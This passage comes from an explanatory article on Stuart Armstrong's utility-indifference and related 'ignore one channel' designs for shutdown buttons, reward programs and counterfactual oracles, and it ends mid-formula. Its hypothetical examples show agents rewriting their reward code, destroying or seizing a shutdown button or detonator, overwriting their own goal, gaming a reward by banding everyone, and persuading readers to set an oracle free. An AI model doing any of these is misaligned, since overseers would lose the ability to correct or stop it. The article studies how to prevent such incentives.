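# Stuart Armstrong on Maximizing a Quantity While Ignoring Effects Through One Channel

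## What does it mean to ignore one channel, and where did the idea come from?

Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effects through one channel is a way of writing the goal of an artificial agent, a program that chooses actions to bring about some target. The agent pursues its target as usual, except that it earns nothing by influencing the outcome through one route, called the channel. The channel might be the agent's shutdown button, or the software that computes its reward. The idea matters to AI safety because a capable agent may find that the easiest way to get a high score is through the devices people use to score it or stop it. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, worked on designs of this kind from 2010, but the formula that carries the name comes from Jessica Taylor's post *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*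 (2016), which also contains the simplest example.

### An agent that can edit its own reward program

In Taylor's example, an agent tries to maximize its reward, which is a number that a program computes. The agent can also change the program. Suppose the agent sorts parcels, the program gives one point per parcel, and a day's work yields 100 points. A rewritten program could give a million points for an idle day. An agent whose only goal is reward will rewrite the program, and given that goal, this is the correct choice.

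Taylor instead wants to write down the goal "maximize the reward, ignoring the effect through the program's source code". An agent with this goal compares actions as if the code stayed the same whichever one it took. Sorting parcels still scores 100. An hour spent rewriting the code scores nothing, because the score is calculated as if the code still gave one point per parcel, and the agent sorts no parcels in that hour.

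Under the channel goal, the agent neither gains nor loses from a change to the program, so it has no reason to make or prevent one. If the designers instead banned changes by penalizing the agent for every one, they would give it a reason to guard the program, perhaps against an engineer who had come to fix a bug. The agent still pays attention to the program under the channel goal, because it has to know what the code rewards in order to know to sort parcels.

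The instruction to "hold the code the same" is ambiguous, though. It could mean the code on the day the engineers switch the agent on, or the code that will exist after the agent and the people around it have acted. For a reward program, the first reading seems natural enough. A shutdown button is harder, because whether anyone will press it is still undecided when the agent starts to plan, and may depend on how the agent behaves. The formal proposals differ mostly in how they resolve this ambiguity.

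### Expected utility, and two ways of supposing something

All of these proposals describe the agent with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. For each action, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by the probability of that outcome given the action, then adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent picks the action with the highest one. For example, an action with a 70% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 30% chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 7, so the agent picks it over an action that is certain to produce an outcome worth 6. Saying that the agent "prefers" or "cares about" something is shorthand for a difference in these sums.

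Real systems need not work like this. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) gives two reasons for studying agents that do. They are much easier to analyse than agents in general, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that any agent able to modify itself would turn itself into an agent of this kind.

Ignoring a channel also requires the distinction between conditioning and intervention, which comes from the theory of cause and effect. Conditioning means learning that a variable has a certain value and revising your beliefs about everything connected with it, including its causes. If you hear the smoke alarm in your kitchen, you think a fire more likely, because fires set off alarms. Intervention means setting the value from outside, so that its effects follow but your beliefs about its usual causes stay the same. If you press the alarm's test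 button, the noise still wakes the neighbours, but you do not think a fire any more likely, because you know what caused the noise. The usual notation for setting a variable B to the value b is do(B=b).

Learning that a button has been pressed differs in the same way from supposing it, for an agent with a shutdown button. An agent that learns somebody has pressed the button can infer that something probably went wrong. If it only supposes that the button is set to "pressed", it can infer nothing about what led to the press. A goal that ignores the button needs the agent to suppose the button's state in this second way, so that its actions are not judged by their effect on the button.

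### The man with the detonator

Armstrong's first attempt came six years before Taylor's post and does not use the language of interventions. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motivations its makers do not fully understand. They want it to cooperate with humanity and, if it won't, they want to be able to destroy it before it defects, so they put someone in a room with a finger on a detonator. Armstrong notes that an AI planning to misbehave would only have to get control of the explosives, the detonator or the person first, which is a slight extra difficulty for a very intelligent system.

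If the AI counted being blown up as exactly as good as defecting successfully, it might still defect, but it would most likely leave the explosives alone, since a plan that does so is simpler and has fewer ways to fail. The explosives would then still be there to stop it.

Armstrong points out that giving "blown up" the same utility as "defects successfully" is not a useful way to get this result, because it requires knowing what utility the AI assigns to defection. Anyone who knew that could set it to minus infinity and would not need explosives. His method has to work even when nobody can say what the AI's utility function amounts to, or even define defection. It requires only that the designers can access and change the function.

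He therefore attaches the explosives to some chance event X, such as a quantum measurement, whose outcome X = 1 leads to detonation with very high probability. He then alters the AI's utility function u so that the AI gains nothing from either outcome. The alteration starts by sorting the possible worlds into groups. Two worlds belong to the same group E if they have the same history up to the moment of X. Each group then splits in two: E1 holds the worlds where X = 1, and E0 the worlds where X = 0. Write U(E1) for the utility the AI would expect if it were certain to end up in E1, and U(E0) likewise. The new utility function v leaves every world in E0 as it was, and for every world in E1 sets

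v = u − U(E1) + U(E0).

Suppose a group has U(E0) = 10 and U(E1) = 2, and let p be the probability that X = 1. Under the old function, the AI's expected utility is 10(1 − p) + 2p = 10 − 8p. This is 2.8 at p = 0.9 and 9.2 at p = 0.1, so the AI would give up as much as 6.4 units of utility to lower p from 0.9 to 0.1. The correction adds 8 to the utility of every world in E1, which raises the average over E1 from 2 to 10. Expected utility is then 10(1 − p) + 10p = 10, whatever the value of p. The AI no longer gains anything by changing p, so it would not give up even a small amount of utility to do so.

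The correction is the same for every world in E1, so it does not change how those worlds rank. If E1 contains two equally likely worlds worth 1 and 3, the correction makes them worth 9 and 11. If the AI finds itself in E1 and is still running, it will work towards the better one just as before.

Perhaps less obviously, the AI also stops preparing for X = 1. Suppose it can build a factory (worth 10 if X = 0, 2 if X = 1) or dig a bunker (worth 7 if X = 0, 6 if X = 1). With p at 0.9, the original agent digs, since the bunker gives 6.1 and the factory 2.8. The two actions lead to different histories, so each gets its own correction, 8 for the factory and 1 for the bunker. The corrected agent therefore compares 10 with 7 and builds the factory, as it would for any other value of p. Armstrong proves that, in general, an agent that maximizes v makes the same decisions up to the moment of X whatever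 the value of p. So an AI that knows the explosives will almost certainly go off behaves, until they do, exactly like one that thinks they almost certainly won't.

Worlds are sorted by their history before X because a single correction, based on the average over all worlds with X = 1 and the average over all worlds with X = 0, can fail when the AI learns something new. Armstrong once illustrated this with an AI that may or may not have a backup copy of itself. Every world is worth 2 except the one where the AI blows up without a backup, which is worth 0. If a backup is as likely as not, the worlds with an explosion average 1 and those without average 2, so a single correction adds 1 to each world with an explosion, and the AI is indifferent. If it then learns that it has no backup, the explosion is worth 1 to it and survival is worth 2, so it again has a reason to tamper with the detonator.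 Sorting by history avoids this because whether a backup exists is settled before X. Explosions then get a correction of 2 in the group of worlds without a backup and none in the group with one. The proof in the 2010 report relies on the same point. Worlds in a group are identical up to X, so any evidence the AI gets before X either rules out the whole group or leaves it intact, and the corrected averages within the group stay equal.

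Armstrong acknowledges that much could go wrong. He advises using a real physical chance event, such as a quantum measurement or at least a coin toss in chaotic surroundings, rather than one that only reflects the AI's ignorance. If the AI became certain before X that X = 0 could not happen, the correction would require the average utility of a set of worlds with total probability zero. That average is zero divided by zero, so the AI's behavior would depend on how its programmers handled that case.

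Another worry is that people are unlikely to be able to sort all possible worlds into groups. The AI would be better at it, but would then be in charge of part of its own restraint. Armstrong's partial answer is that the AI can start with coarse groups and refine them later without spoiling its earlier calculations, as long as X is independent of everything before it. People who have only a rough version of the utility function can at least check that the two sides balance in the groups they can tell apart.

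The last warning is about self-modification. Applying the correction, or filter, a second time changes nothing, and any utility function it leaves unchanged is indifferent to X. Armstrong thinks an AI rewriting itself would plausibly move from one such function to another, unless it had an outside reason not to, such as a rival that threatened to destroy every AI with the filter, but he does not claim this is guaranteed. The AI could also follow the filter exactly yet defeat its purpose by raising the value of defecting in worlds where X never happens. This limits the result, because the theorem covers an agent that keeps v, while the detonator was meant for an AI that its makers do not trust.

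### Two designs from 2015

Five years later, Armstrong (2015) made a chance event central to the idea. *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, a short post of 12 February, asks how to define what would have happened if some event had gone the other way. Armstrong proposes finding a random event X that the AI cannot influence, such as a chaotic process or the recorded but unrevealed result of a past process. The designers then arrange the world so that whatever matters depends on X. For example, a question-answering system's output might be erased before anyone reads it if X comes out one way, or a shutdown mechanism might take effect only if somebody presses the button and X = 1. The designers can make X = 1 almost certain, so that the button nearly always works, while X = 0 stays possible. "What if the button had no effect?" then means "what if X = 0?"

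X is useful because the AI cannot influence it. The AI's behaviour can affect a person's decision to press a button, so supposing that nobody presses it also involves assumptions about what the AI did and how people reacted. But learning that X = 0 gives the AI no information about the past, so conditioning on X = 0 and setting X to 0 by intervention give the same answer, unlike in the smoke alarm example.

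Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that this looked to him like causal decision theory under another name. Causal decision theory tells an agent to judge an action only by what the action causes, and it is known to have trouble with predictors. In Newcomb's problem, an almost infallible predictor, Omega, puts a million dollars in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. Agents that take only the closed box end up rich, but a causal decision theorist takes both because the choice cannot change what is already in the closed box. Soares argued that an agent that reasons as though X = 0 will also take both boxes, where X = 1 means that Omega predicted correctly and X = 0 means that the agent's act may differ from the prediction.

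Armstrong did not at first see the connection, and it took another round to find out why. By "counterfactual" Soares meant the agent's picture of the world in which it takes a given action. An agent playing against its own copy has to decide whether, in the world where it defects, the copy defects too. Soares could think of some easy ways to make a random event settle that, a few of them essentially equivalent to causal decision theory, and he asked which one Armstrong had in mind. Armstrong answered that he had not meant the recipe for that purpose. His counterfactuals concern an event, possibly a past one, that could have turned out otherwise, and the agent's own choice is not such an event. The idea was to put something harder to hack in place of the button press. That seems a fair answer to the objection as Soares put it, since the recipe can sit on top of whatever theory the agent uses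 to choose its actions. It also makes the recipe more modest than the post's first lines suggest. (Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had a separate complaint in the same thread, about resting so much on very improbable events.)

The second design followed within a month. *New(ish) AI control ideas* (2015), an index to Armstrong's proposals, lists it under 5 March 2015 as "false thermodynamic miracles". The aim is to get an AI to act as though something were true when the AI knows perfectly well that it is almost certainly false. X now stands for a freak event that the AI can neither cause nor make more likely. In Armstrong's example a signal travels down a wire through a noisy gas, and X is the absurdly rare case in which the random motion of the molecules wipes out the signal and writes another in its place. The AI gets a fixed utility C in every world where this does not happen,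 and its ordinary utility u in the worlds where it does. So it maximizes

P(not X)·C + P(X)·u,

with u standing for the utility it expects if X happens.

The first term is the same for every action, because the AI can change neither C nor the probability of X, so the AI chooses by u alone. Suppose P(X) is one in a million, C is 50, and one action gives u = 10 while another gives u = 4. The totals differ by only six millionths, but a maximizer still picks the first action because its total is larger. The size of C makes no difference. The AI's beliefs remain accurate, but it acts as if X had happened because its actions affect its utility only if X happens. This requires that the AI be unable to change the probability of X. If it could make X more likely, C would no longer cancel, and an AI that expected u to be greater than C if X happened would try to make X happen.

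Armstrong then has the wire lead to a second AI, which switches on only if it receives a particular code of 100 binary digits. The designers send the code, and it will almost certainly arrive. But in the worlds that count for the first AI, molecular noise has replaced the code with 100 random digits, and the chance that these match the code is one in 2^100, or about one in 10^30. So the first AI plans as though the second will stay off.

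When the code arrives and the second AI switches on, the first AI can still act sensibly because one kind of world that counts for it remains possible, the kind in which a miracle replaced the code with an identical code. The second AI is running in that world too, so the first adapts to its presence as any sensible agent would. The first AI could foresee having to change course, but it does not hedge beforehand because the worlds where hedging would help make up one part in 2^100 of those that count. The drawback is that the designers have to think hard about what people would do after a real miracle, since the AI is planning for that case.

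### Who proposed what

By the spring of 2015, other researchers were treating indifference as Armstrong's idea. *Forum digest* (2015), a guide to posts on an online alignment research forum, current to 21 March of that year, describes utility indifference as adding rewards to an agent's utility function so that the agent gets the same utility whether or not people change its goals, and attaches Armstrong's name to it. Koen Holtman, who has written on the same problems, later asked that a citation of the 2015 paper *Corrigibility* include Armstrong among the paper's authors because, Holtman wrote, Armstrong came up with indifference methods.

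The 2016 objective has a different origin. Taylor says in her post that Chris Olah, a machine-learning researcher, had the idea and that she helped formalize it. She writes that the result seems quite similar to utility indifference, but her rule has no correction term. When the agent evaluates each alternative, the rule draws the channel's state from the agent's own overall behaviour. Armstrong (2016) replied in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, where he credits the idea to Taylor and Olah and suggests achieving the same end by taking the channel's probabilities from a separate, fixed pattern of behaviour. Both pieces were public by 7 April 2016, the date of a comment under Taylor's post that links to the reply.

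## How would an agent choose its actions under this rule?

Under Taylor and Olah's rule, an agent evaluates its options as if it acted twice. The first act decides only the state of the channel. The second decides everything else, and it is the only one the agent tries to improve. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, the objective is

v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, B ~ P(B | do(A)), A′ ~ d′ and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

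E stands for expected value, and "~" means "drawn at random from". Both d and d′ are probability distributions over actions, such as "sort parcels with probability 0.7, rewrite the program with probability 0.3". To compute the score, we draw an action A from d and keep only the state B in which A leaves the channel. We then draw a second action A′ from d′, independently of the first. We set the channel to B from outside, so that A′ cannot affect it, and let A′ produce the outcome C. The utility function U assigns C a number, and v_d(d′) is the average of that number over all such draws.

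A distribution d is optimal if no d′ scores higher against d than d itself does. Such a d is a fixed point because it is a best response to the channel probabilities it produces. The agent acts by drawing one action from d.

For the parcel-sorting agent, "always sort" is a fixed point because it leaves the program unchanged, and sorting is the best response to that program. "Always rewrite" is not a fixed point if rewriting takes any effort. With the program held fixed in its new form, which rewards idleness, the agent would do better to idle from the start than to spend an hour making a change that is already in place. If rewriting took no effort, it would tie with idling, and "always rewrite" would also be a fixed point.

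The formula sets B by intervention. *Utility indifference*, an article on the reference site Arbital that shares its title with Armstrong's 2010 report, explains why. In a simpler version, the agent would condition on the button's state. It could then arrange to press the button only if something bad happens, so that an unpressed button would be a good sign. There might also be no stable action, because each such arrangement changes the press probability that made it attractive.

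With the intervention in place, a solution always exists. Taylor's proof uses Kakutani's fixed point theorem, which John Nash also used to show that games have equilibria. The theorem applies because the possible distributions form a closed, connected shape without dents (a line segment for two actions, a triangle for three). If two distributions tie for the best response to d, any mixture of them also ties, since the score is an average. And if d changes gradually, a sequence of best responses can only converge to another best response. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that at least one d is among its own best responses. A program that finds Nash equilibria could compute such a d, although Taylor expects this to be hard in most practical cases.

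The theorem requires mixtures of actions, so the solution may have to be random. A commenter under the post gave an example. The agent outputs 0 or 1, an antagonist sees the digit and outputs another, and the agent scores 1 if the two differ. The antagonist always copies the agent's digit, so the agent always gets 0. "Always output 0" is not stable, because the agent would do better with a 1 if the antagonist's 0 stayed fixed. "Always output 1" fails for the same reason. Only a fair coin flip is stable. Its score under the objective is 0.5, even though the antagonist still copies every digit and the agent actually gets 0.

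### A game with four actions

Taylor's example has the same gap between the score and the real result. The agent can shut down at once, press its shutdown button and then shut down, make ten paperclips, or destroy the button and make nine. If it makes ten, a human presses the button. The channel B is whether the button ends up pressed. Utility is the number of paperclips unless the button is pressed, in which case the agent earns utility only by shutting down.

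| Action | Button in reality | Utility if B is held at "unpressed" | Utility if B is held at "pressed" | Real utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | unpressed | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Press, then shut down | pressed | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Make ten paperclips | pressed | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroy button, make nine | unpressed | 9 | 0 | 9 |

An ordinary maximizer chooses by the last column and destroys the button. The channel rule uses the two columns before it, and under that rule no single action is stable. If the agent shuts down or destroys the button, the button is left unpressed, and the best response to an unpressed button is to make ten paperclips. If the agent presses the button or makes ten paperclips, the button is left pressed, and the best response is then to shut down at once.

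Suppose the agent randomizes among its actions, and let p be the probability that the button ends up pressed. Shutting down then scores 10p, pressing the button 5p, making ten paperclips 10(1 − p) and destroying the button 9(1 − p). If p is below 1/2, the agent should always make ten paperclips, but then p would be 1. If p is above 1/2, it should always shut down, but then p would be 0. So p must be 1/2, where shutting down and making ten paperclips both score 5, destroying the button scores 4.5 and pressing it scores 2.5. The agent therefore mixes the two best actions. Of these two, only making paperclips leads to a press, so the agent must choose each half the time to keep p at 1/2.

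The objective scores this mixture at 5, but its real utility is 0. Half the time the agent shuts down although nobody asked it to, and the other half it makes ten paperclips that are worth nothing because the human presses the button. The score is 5 because the objective draws A and A′ separately, which makes four pairs equally likely. If both draws are "shut down" or both are "make ten", the result is worth 0. If A is "shut down" and A′ is "make ten", the agent makes ten paperclips with the button unpressed, which is worth 10. If A is "make ten" and A′ is "shut down", the agent shuts down with the button pressed, which is also worth 10. The average is 5, but the agent really acts only once, so the two pairs worth 10 never occur.

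So the agent uses v_d to choose actions, but v_d does not predict how well they will turn out. It does what Taylor and Olah wanted in one respect, since the agent neither presses nor destroys the button. But because the agent ignores its effect on the button, it cannot avoid plans that fail because of that effect. The protection against destroying the button is also weak, because destroying it scores lower than the stable mixture only because the agent then makes one fewer paperclip. If the agent could destroy the button and still make ten, destroying it would tie for best, and some stable mixtures would include it.

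### Ten steps and a visible button

Part of the problem in the four-action game is that the agent commits to an action before it can see the button. Taylor's second game has ten steps. At each step, the agent can make a paperclip, press the button, destroy the button, or shut down for the rest of the game. The human presses the button once there are eight paperclips, unless the agent has destroyed it, and the agent can see whether the button has been pressed. If nobody ever presses the button, utility is again the number of paperclips. Otherwise, it is the number of steps the agent spends switched off. The agent now chooses among policies, which are complete plans for responding to whatever it sees, and B records the button's state at every step.

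The obvious policies fail as before. For instance, if the agent destroys the button and makes nine paperclips, the button is left unpressed, and given that the button is unpressed, the agent would have done better to make ten.

In Taylor's solution, the agent flips a coin to decide whether to make seven paperclips or eight, then shuts down. The human presses the button only if it makes eight, so p = 1/2. At that probability, a plan to make n paperclips and then stop scores n/2 + (10 − n)/2, which is 5 for every n. All such plans tie, so any mixture that leads to a press half the time seems to be stable. Taylor mentions another mixture, in which the agent makes seven paperclips half the time and ten the other half. This one is less desirable, because an agent that makes ten keeps working for two steps after the human has pressed the button. She looked for other rules that would prevent this,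 but found none that was reflectively stable. A rule is reflectively stable if an agent able to rewrite itself would keep it.

A commenter objected that the agent can do better by watching the button. Suppose the human presses it after step eight with probability 1/2, whatever the agent does. The agent can make eight paperclips and then check the button. If the human has pressed it, the agent shuts down for the last two steps and earns 2. Otherwise, it makes two more paperclips and earns 10. Its average is 6, which is more than 5, so Taylor's mixture is not a best response to itself.

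A further comment reworked the game with this in mind. Once the agent sees a press, anything except shutting down is a mistake, so it need only consider plans of the form "make n paperclips, but stop if the human presses the button". For n up to 8, such a plan scores n(1 − p) + (10 − n)p. Making nine scores 9 − 7p and making ten scores 10 − 8p, so ten is always better than nine when p is below 1. The best plan is then either to shut down at once, which scores 10p, or to aim for ten. These tie when 10p = 10 − 8p, or p = 5/9. If p were lower, the agent would always aim for ten, making a press certain. If p were higher, the agent would always shut down at once, and there would be no press. The solution is therefore to aim for ten with probability 5/9 and to shut down at once with probability 4/9.

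This mixture scores 50/9, about 5.6. In reality, the agent that aims for ten makes eight paperclips, sees the human press the button and stops, which earns 2. The agent that shuts down at once earns nothing. The mixture's real utility is therefore 5/9 × 2 = 10/9, or about 1.1.

Taylor's original mixture would actually have averaged 4.5, getting 7 half the time and 2 the other half. The correction therefore raises the score while lowering the real result. But it removes the unwelcome behaviour, at least in this game, because an agent that can see the button stops when the human presses it, without needing an extra rule. The remaining loss comes from the plan itself. An agent that took account of its effect on the button could make seven paperclips, stop, and get 7 without touching the button.

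### Armstrong's fixed weights

Armstrong's *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* avoids the fixed point. Let e be the agent's background evidence. An ordinary agent picks the action a that maximizes

Σ_b P(b | a, e) Σ_c P(c | b, a, e) U(c),

which weights each state b of the channel by its probability given the action. Armstrong replaces P(b | a, e) with P(b | e), so that the weights are the same for every action. If B really does depend on what the agent does, P(b | e) has no value until someone says what the agent is supposed to be doing. The design therefore needs a second, implicit distribution over actions, a reference behaviour that the agent does not optimize. In a causal diagram, this amounts to cutting the arrow from the action to the channel.

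Finding the best action is now ordinary maximization, and a single action always suffices. Which action is best depends heavily on the reference. In the four-action game, if the reference is to shut down at once, it leads to no press, so the agent gives a press no weight and makes ten paperclips. If the reference is to make ten paperclips, the agent gives a press full weight and shuts down. Either choice actually earns 0. If the reference is a random choice among the four actions, it leads to a press half the time, so shutting down and making ten paperclips tie.

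(This reads Armstrong's P(c | b, a, e) as an intervention on b. Read literally, it is undefined for ten paperclips and an unpressed button, because in this game the two never occur together. Conditioning also lets the agent exploit coincidences between the button and other events, and a comment under *Double indifference is better indifference* (2016) accordingly writes the rule with fixed weights q(b) and do(B=b).)

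According to Armstrong, both designs use two distributions over actions, but Taylor and Olah require the two to be the same. Under their condition, no change to the distribution of actions can improve the score if the distribution of the channel stays fixed. He likens this to a condition on a derivative. In the four-action game, let x be the probability that the first draw makes ten paperclips and y the probability that the second does, with shutting down as the only alternative. The score is 10y(1 − x) + 10x(1 − y). With x fixed, a small increase in y changes the score at a rate of 10 − 20x, which is zero exactly at x = 1/2, the stable mixture. Armstrong's rule instead stipulates x and then picks the best y.

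Armstrong suspected that his own version might behave oddly, since the implicit distribution need not be a natural one, and he was also unsure of the "transitive properties" of Taylor and Olah's. The first reply to his note gave an example of how the implicit distribution could cause trouble. If the reference is to act at random, and random actions never lead people to press the button, the agent will be confident in real life that nobody will press it, and so will put no effort into checking.

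*Stop buttons and causal graphs*, whose author later arrived independently at fixed weights, has an example of what this can cost. An AI has to fill a cauldron, and its stop button will not work until someone repairs a circuit breaker. If the AI treats the button as certainly unpressed, the repair is a waste of time. If it treats a press as a 50% chance that it cannot alter, it will pay a small price to repair the breaker or to find out the button's state. It still has no reason to keep off the button, and might step on it if someone left it on the floor. (The author has since marked the design as obsolete, because it makes bad side bets.)

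The choice of weights also separates these designs from utility indifference, which Armstrong, in the discussion of double indifference, regarded as a different thing. *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* (2016) nevertheless fits all of them, roughly, into one formula. With U_a as the utility function for an unpressed button, U_b as the one for a pressed button, and w as the weight on a press, the agent maximizes

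(1 − w)·E[U_a | do(no press)] + w·E[U_b | do(press)].

A constant w gives Armstrong's fixed weights. Setting w to the real probability of a press, as a fixed point, gives Taylor and Olah's rule. A w close to 0 gives a variant of utility indifference. The post also describes a physical version, where a hidden mechanism very occasionally jams the button or pushes it down, and the agent gets utility only when that happens. If w is 1/2, the agent gathers resources beforehand and puts off important decisions until it has seen whether the button is pressed.

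The three rules can lead to different choices between the earlier factory (worth 10 without the feared event and 2 with it) and bunker (worth 7 and 6). Suppose the event is a button press with a 90% chance of happening whatever the agent does. The indifferent agent still builds the factory. Taylor and Olah's agent uses the actual 90% chance and digs the bunker. Armstrong's agent digs the bunker only if its reference behaviour gives a press a weight above 3/7. Taylor and Olah's rule is harder to compute, but it is the only one of the three that bases the agent's preparations on the actual chance of a press.

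People who replied to Armstrong's note suggested ways to bring his weights closer to reality, such as taking them from a well-calibrated predictor of the agent. But the agent would act on the forecast, so the forecast would be right only if it were a fixed point. In the four-action game, announcing any press probability other than 1/2 would make the forecast wrong.

Another suggestion was to recompute the weights at every step. The agent would take account of its past actions and observations, and would treat only its next action as if it were random. An agent typing a message bit by bit would assume that each new bit would not affect the channel, but would keep learning from the bits it had already typed. Once it had done something likely to provoke a press, it would start watching the button, even if it had not expected to. The reply was that a press may depend on much more than the next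 action, so the weights need an assumed policy for the rest of the game.

According to the same reply, such an agent probably wouldn't leave its own updating alone. Suppose the agent starts out believing there is a 10% chance that the button will be pressed. It foresees that after making eight paperclips it will raise this estimate to near certainty and spend a step preparing to stop. It currently believes the chance is 10% whatever it does, so the preparation looks like a waste. If it could rewrite itself, it would fix its estimate at 10% before making the first paperclip.

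## How did Armstrong use the idea in indifference methods and counterfactual oracles?

Armstrong also used a reference behaviour where the channel decides which goal the agent will have. He called this method stratification. In the example in *Simplified explanation of stratification*, people have written an AI's goal, either the utility function u or the utility function v, on a sheet of paper. In an hour, the AI will read the sheet and adopt the goal written there. Until then, it can write something else on the sheet.

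Suppose the AI thinks u and v equally likely, and can achieve 10 if it works on u but only 4 if it works on v. If it leaves the sheet alone, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If it writes u on the sheet, it gets 10. An ordinary maximizer therefore writes u on the sheet, regardless of what people wrote there.

Armstrong (2017), in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, instead scores each action a by

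P(u | default)·E_u[u | a] + P(v | default)·E_v[v | a].

Here P(u | default) is the probability that the sheet would name u at the end of the hour if the AI followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. E_u[u | a] is the amount of u that action a leads to in the cases where the sheet would have named u. The second term does the same for v.

Overwriting the sheet does not change which goal counts, so in the half of cases where people wrote v, the score still depends on v. If the AI's later self obeys the altered sheet in those cases and achieves nothing toward v, the score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If its later self sticks to the original goal, the score stays at 7. So overwriting either lowers the score by 2 or makes no difference. Reading the sheet early does help, because the AI then knows which goal to start on, and this does no harm. The AI has no particular reason to preserve the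 arrangement by which people set its goal, as Armstrong notes, but it does have a reason to find out what they would have chosen.

The default can be something nobody would want the AI to do, such as Armstrong's extreme example of dissecting people to learn their preferences. If dissection would clearly reveal that people oppose it, the AI doesn't dissect them and instead tries to work out what it would have found. *Stratified learning and action* suggests a more usable default, in which the AI does nothing except learn human values. The actual AI then acts on the values that this pure learner would have estimated, so it gains nothing by skewing its own learning towards values that are easy to satisfy.

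The method has a problem when people change their minds. Suppose they cross out u after half an hour and write v. If they would have done so anyway, the AI switches to v. But if they did it because they saw the AI behaving badly, the AI carries on with u, since they would not have seen that behavior under the default. Armstrong admits this. He wants people to be able to learn from what the AI does without being manipulated by it, but in a causal diagram both are an arrow from the AI's action to people's choice. He doubts that the diagram alone can distinguish them.

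One commenter suggested testing whether the AI is helping people learn by checking whether it brings them sooner to the view they would have reached without it. This test covers only people whose final view stays the same. After talking to Armstrong, the commenter concluded that Armstrong had in mind people whose final view changes for the better, and was not sure that this was desirable.

The limit matters for shutdown because a stop button is mainly for cases where people press it in response to something the AI did. Taylor pointed out to Armstrong that people would be unlikely to shut down an AI that does nothing, so with inaction as the default, the AI would give shutdown almost no weight. If some people are impatient enough to switch off even an idle AI, the AI would try to find out whether its own operators are like that, and it may ignore a real shutdown signal. Armstrong agreed.

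### The robot that hands out wristbands

Armstrong then wrote *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) with Xavier O'Rourke of the Australian National University. The paper compares several ways of removing an agent's interest in an event. Its example is a robot at a concert where only adults may buy alcohol. At the door, the robot can give an attendee a wristband, refuse one, or ask for ID. Later, it serves drinks at the bar. Half the attendees are adults, and each attendee has a two-thirds chance of looking the right age.

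The robot loses one point each time it asks for ID. A human also checks the ID of a random 1% of attendees, corrects any wrong decision about a wristband, and takes a point from the robot for each mistake. At the bar, the robot earns a point for each drink served to somebody with a wristband and loses a point for each drink served to somebody without one.

If the robot bands only people who look old enough, it misjudges a third of the people it bands and a third of those it turns away. The human catches one mistake in a hundred, so the expected penalty is 1/300 per attendee. Half of all attendees get a wristband and buy a drink, so the robot's expected value per attendee is 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300, or just under 0.5.

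If the robot bands everyone, the human catches an underage attendee 1/200 of the time, removes the wristband and deducts a point. Everyone else gets a drink, so the robot's expected reward is 199/200 − 1/200 = 0.99, nearly double what it would get by banding honestly. The problem comes from adding the door and bar rewards together. A robot rewarded only for the door would band people honestly, and one rewarded only for the bar would respect the wristbands.

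The first repair, the policy counterfactual, works much like stratification. The reward for a drink now depends on whether the person would have a wristband if the robot always checked ID, rather than on whether they actually have one. Under that policy, every adult gets a wristband and nobody else does, so the reward depends on age. A drink for somebody who looks old enough is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point, and a drink for somebody who looks too young is worth −1/3. A wristband from the robot changes neither value. Banding a person who looks too young only raises the robot's expected penalty for that person from 1/300 to 2/300. The robot therefore bands only people who look old enough, and never has to carry out the ID checks that define its reward.

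In general, the agent calculates the probability of each possible starting state given what it has seen, and the probability that the default policy would have brought about the event from that state. It multiplies the two for each state and adds up the results. Since the agent's own policy affects neither probability, the event "this would have happened under the default" is unriggable, meaning no policy can change its expected probability.

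However, the real wristband now matters only as evidence of age. Suppose a manager cuts off an adult's wristband because the robot has served that person too much (a case the model leaves out). If the manager would have had no reason to do this under the default policy, the robot keeps serving them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's causal counterfactual is meant for cases like this, where people want to use the event to control the agent. It counts a drink only if a human has checked the attendee's ID, giving one point if the ID was valid and minus one if it was not. The robot cannot influence which attendees are in the random 1% who get checked. At the door, it expects to earn 1/200 of a point per attendee from drinks whether it bands people honestly or bands everyone, because 1/200 is the share who are adults and get checked. Banding everyone only raises the expected penalty from 1/300 to 1/200,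 which lowers the total from 1/600 to zero.

At the bar, the robot usually cannot tell whether a human has checked the person in front of it, but if one has, the wristband is right. If somebody looked old enough and still has the wristband that the robot gave them, the probability that they are an adult is 200/299. The probability that a human has checked any given adult is 1/100, so serving this person a drink is worth an expected 2/299 of a point. No expected loss offsets this gain, because a human who found the person underage would have removed the wristband. The robot therefore serves people with wristbands and refuses people without them.

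So people keep actual control under the causal counterfactual but not under the policy counterfactual. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that once nothing the agent does can alter the event, an agent under the causal counterfactual pursues the reward that goes with the outcome. This requires that the agent can never rule out being in one of the cases that count. If the robot were certain that nobody had checked a particular person, it would have no reason either to serve or to refuse them.

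The paper also applies two older methods to the robot. The first, the method behind the false thermodynamic miracles, makes the robot act as though a human checked every attendee. The second, a correction like the one from 2010, compensates the robot between the door and the bar so that it gains no reward from extra wristbands. This correction is fragile, because an agent that deleted it would lose no expected reward.

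### An oracle that earns points only when nobody reads its answer

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Its answers can still affect the world through the people who read them, and Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) try to remove this channel in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. As a worst case, they assume that at least one possible answer would persuade readers to set the oracle free, and that freedom would bring it the highest possible reward.

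Their counterfactual oracle works as follows. Somebody asks about a quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle gives an answer o. A random device then decides whether to erase the answer. Usually it does not. In that case, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally the device does erase it, an outcome called E. Nobody then sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true value of F and scores the oracle against it. The reward is

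R = I_E · S(F, o),

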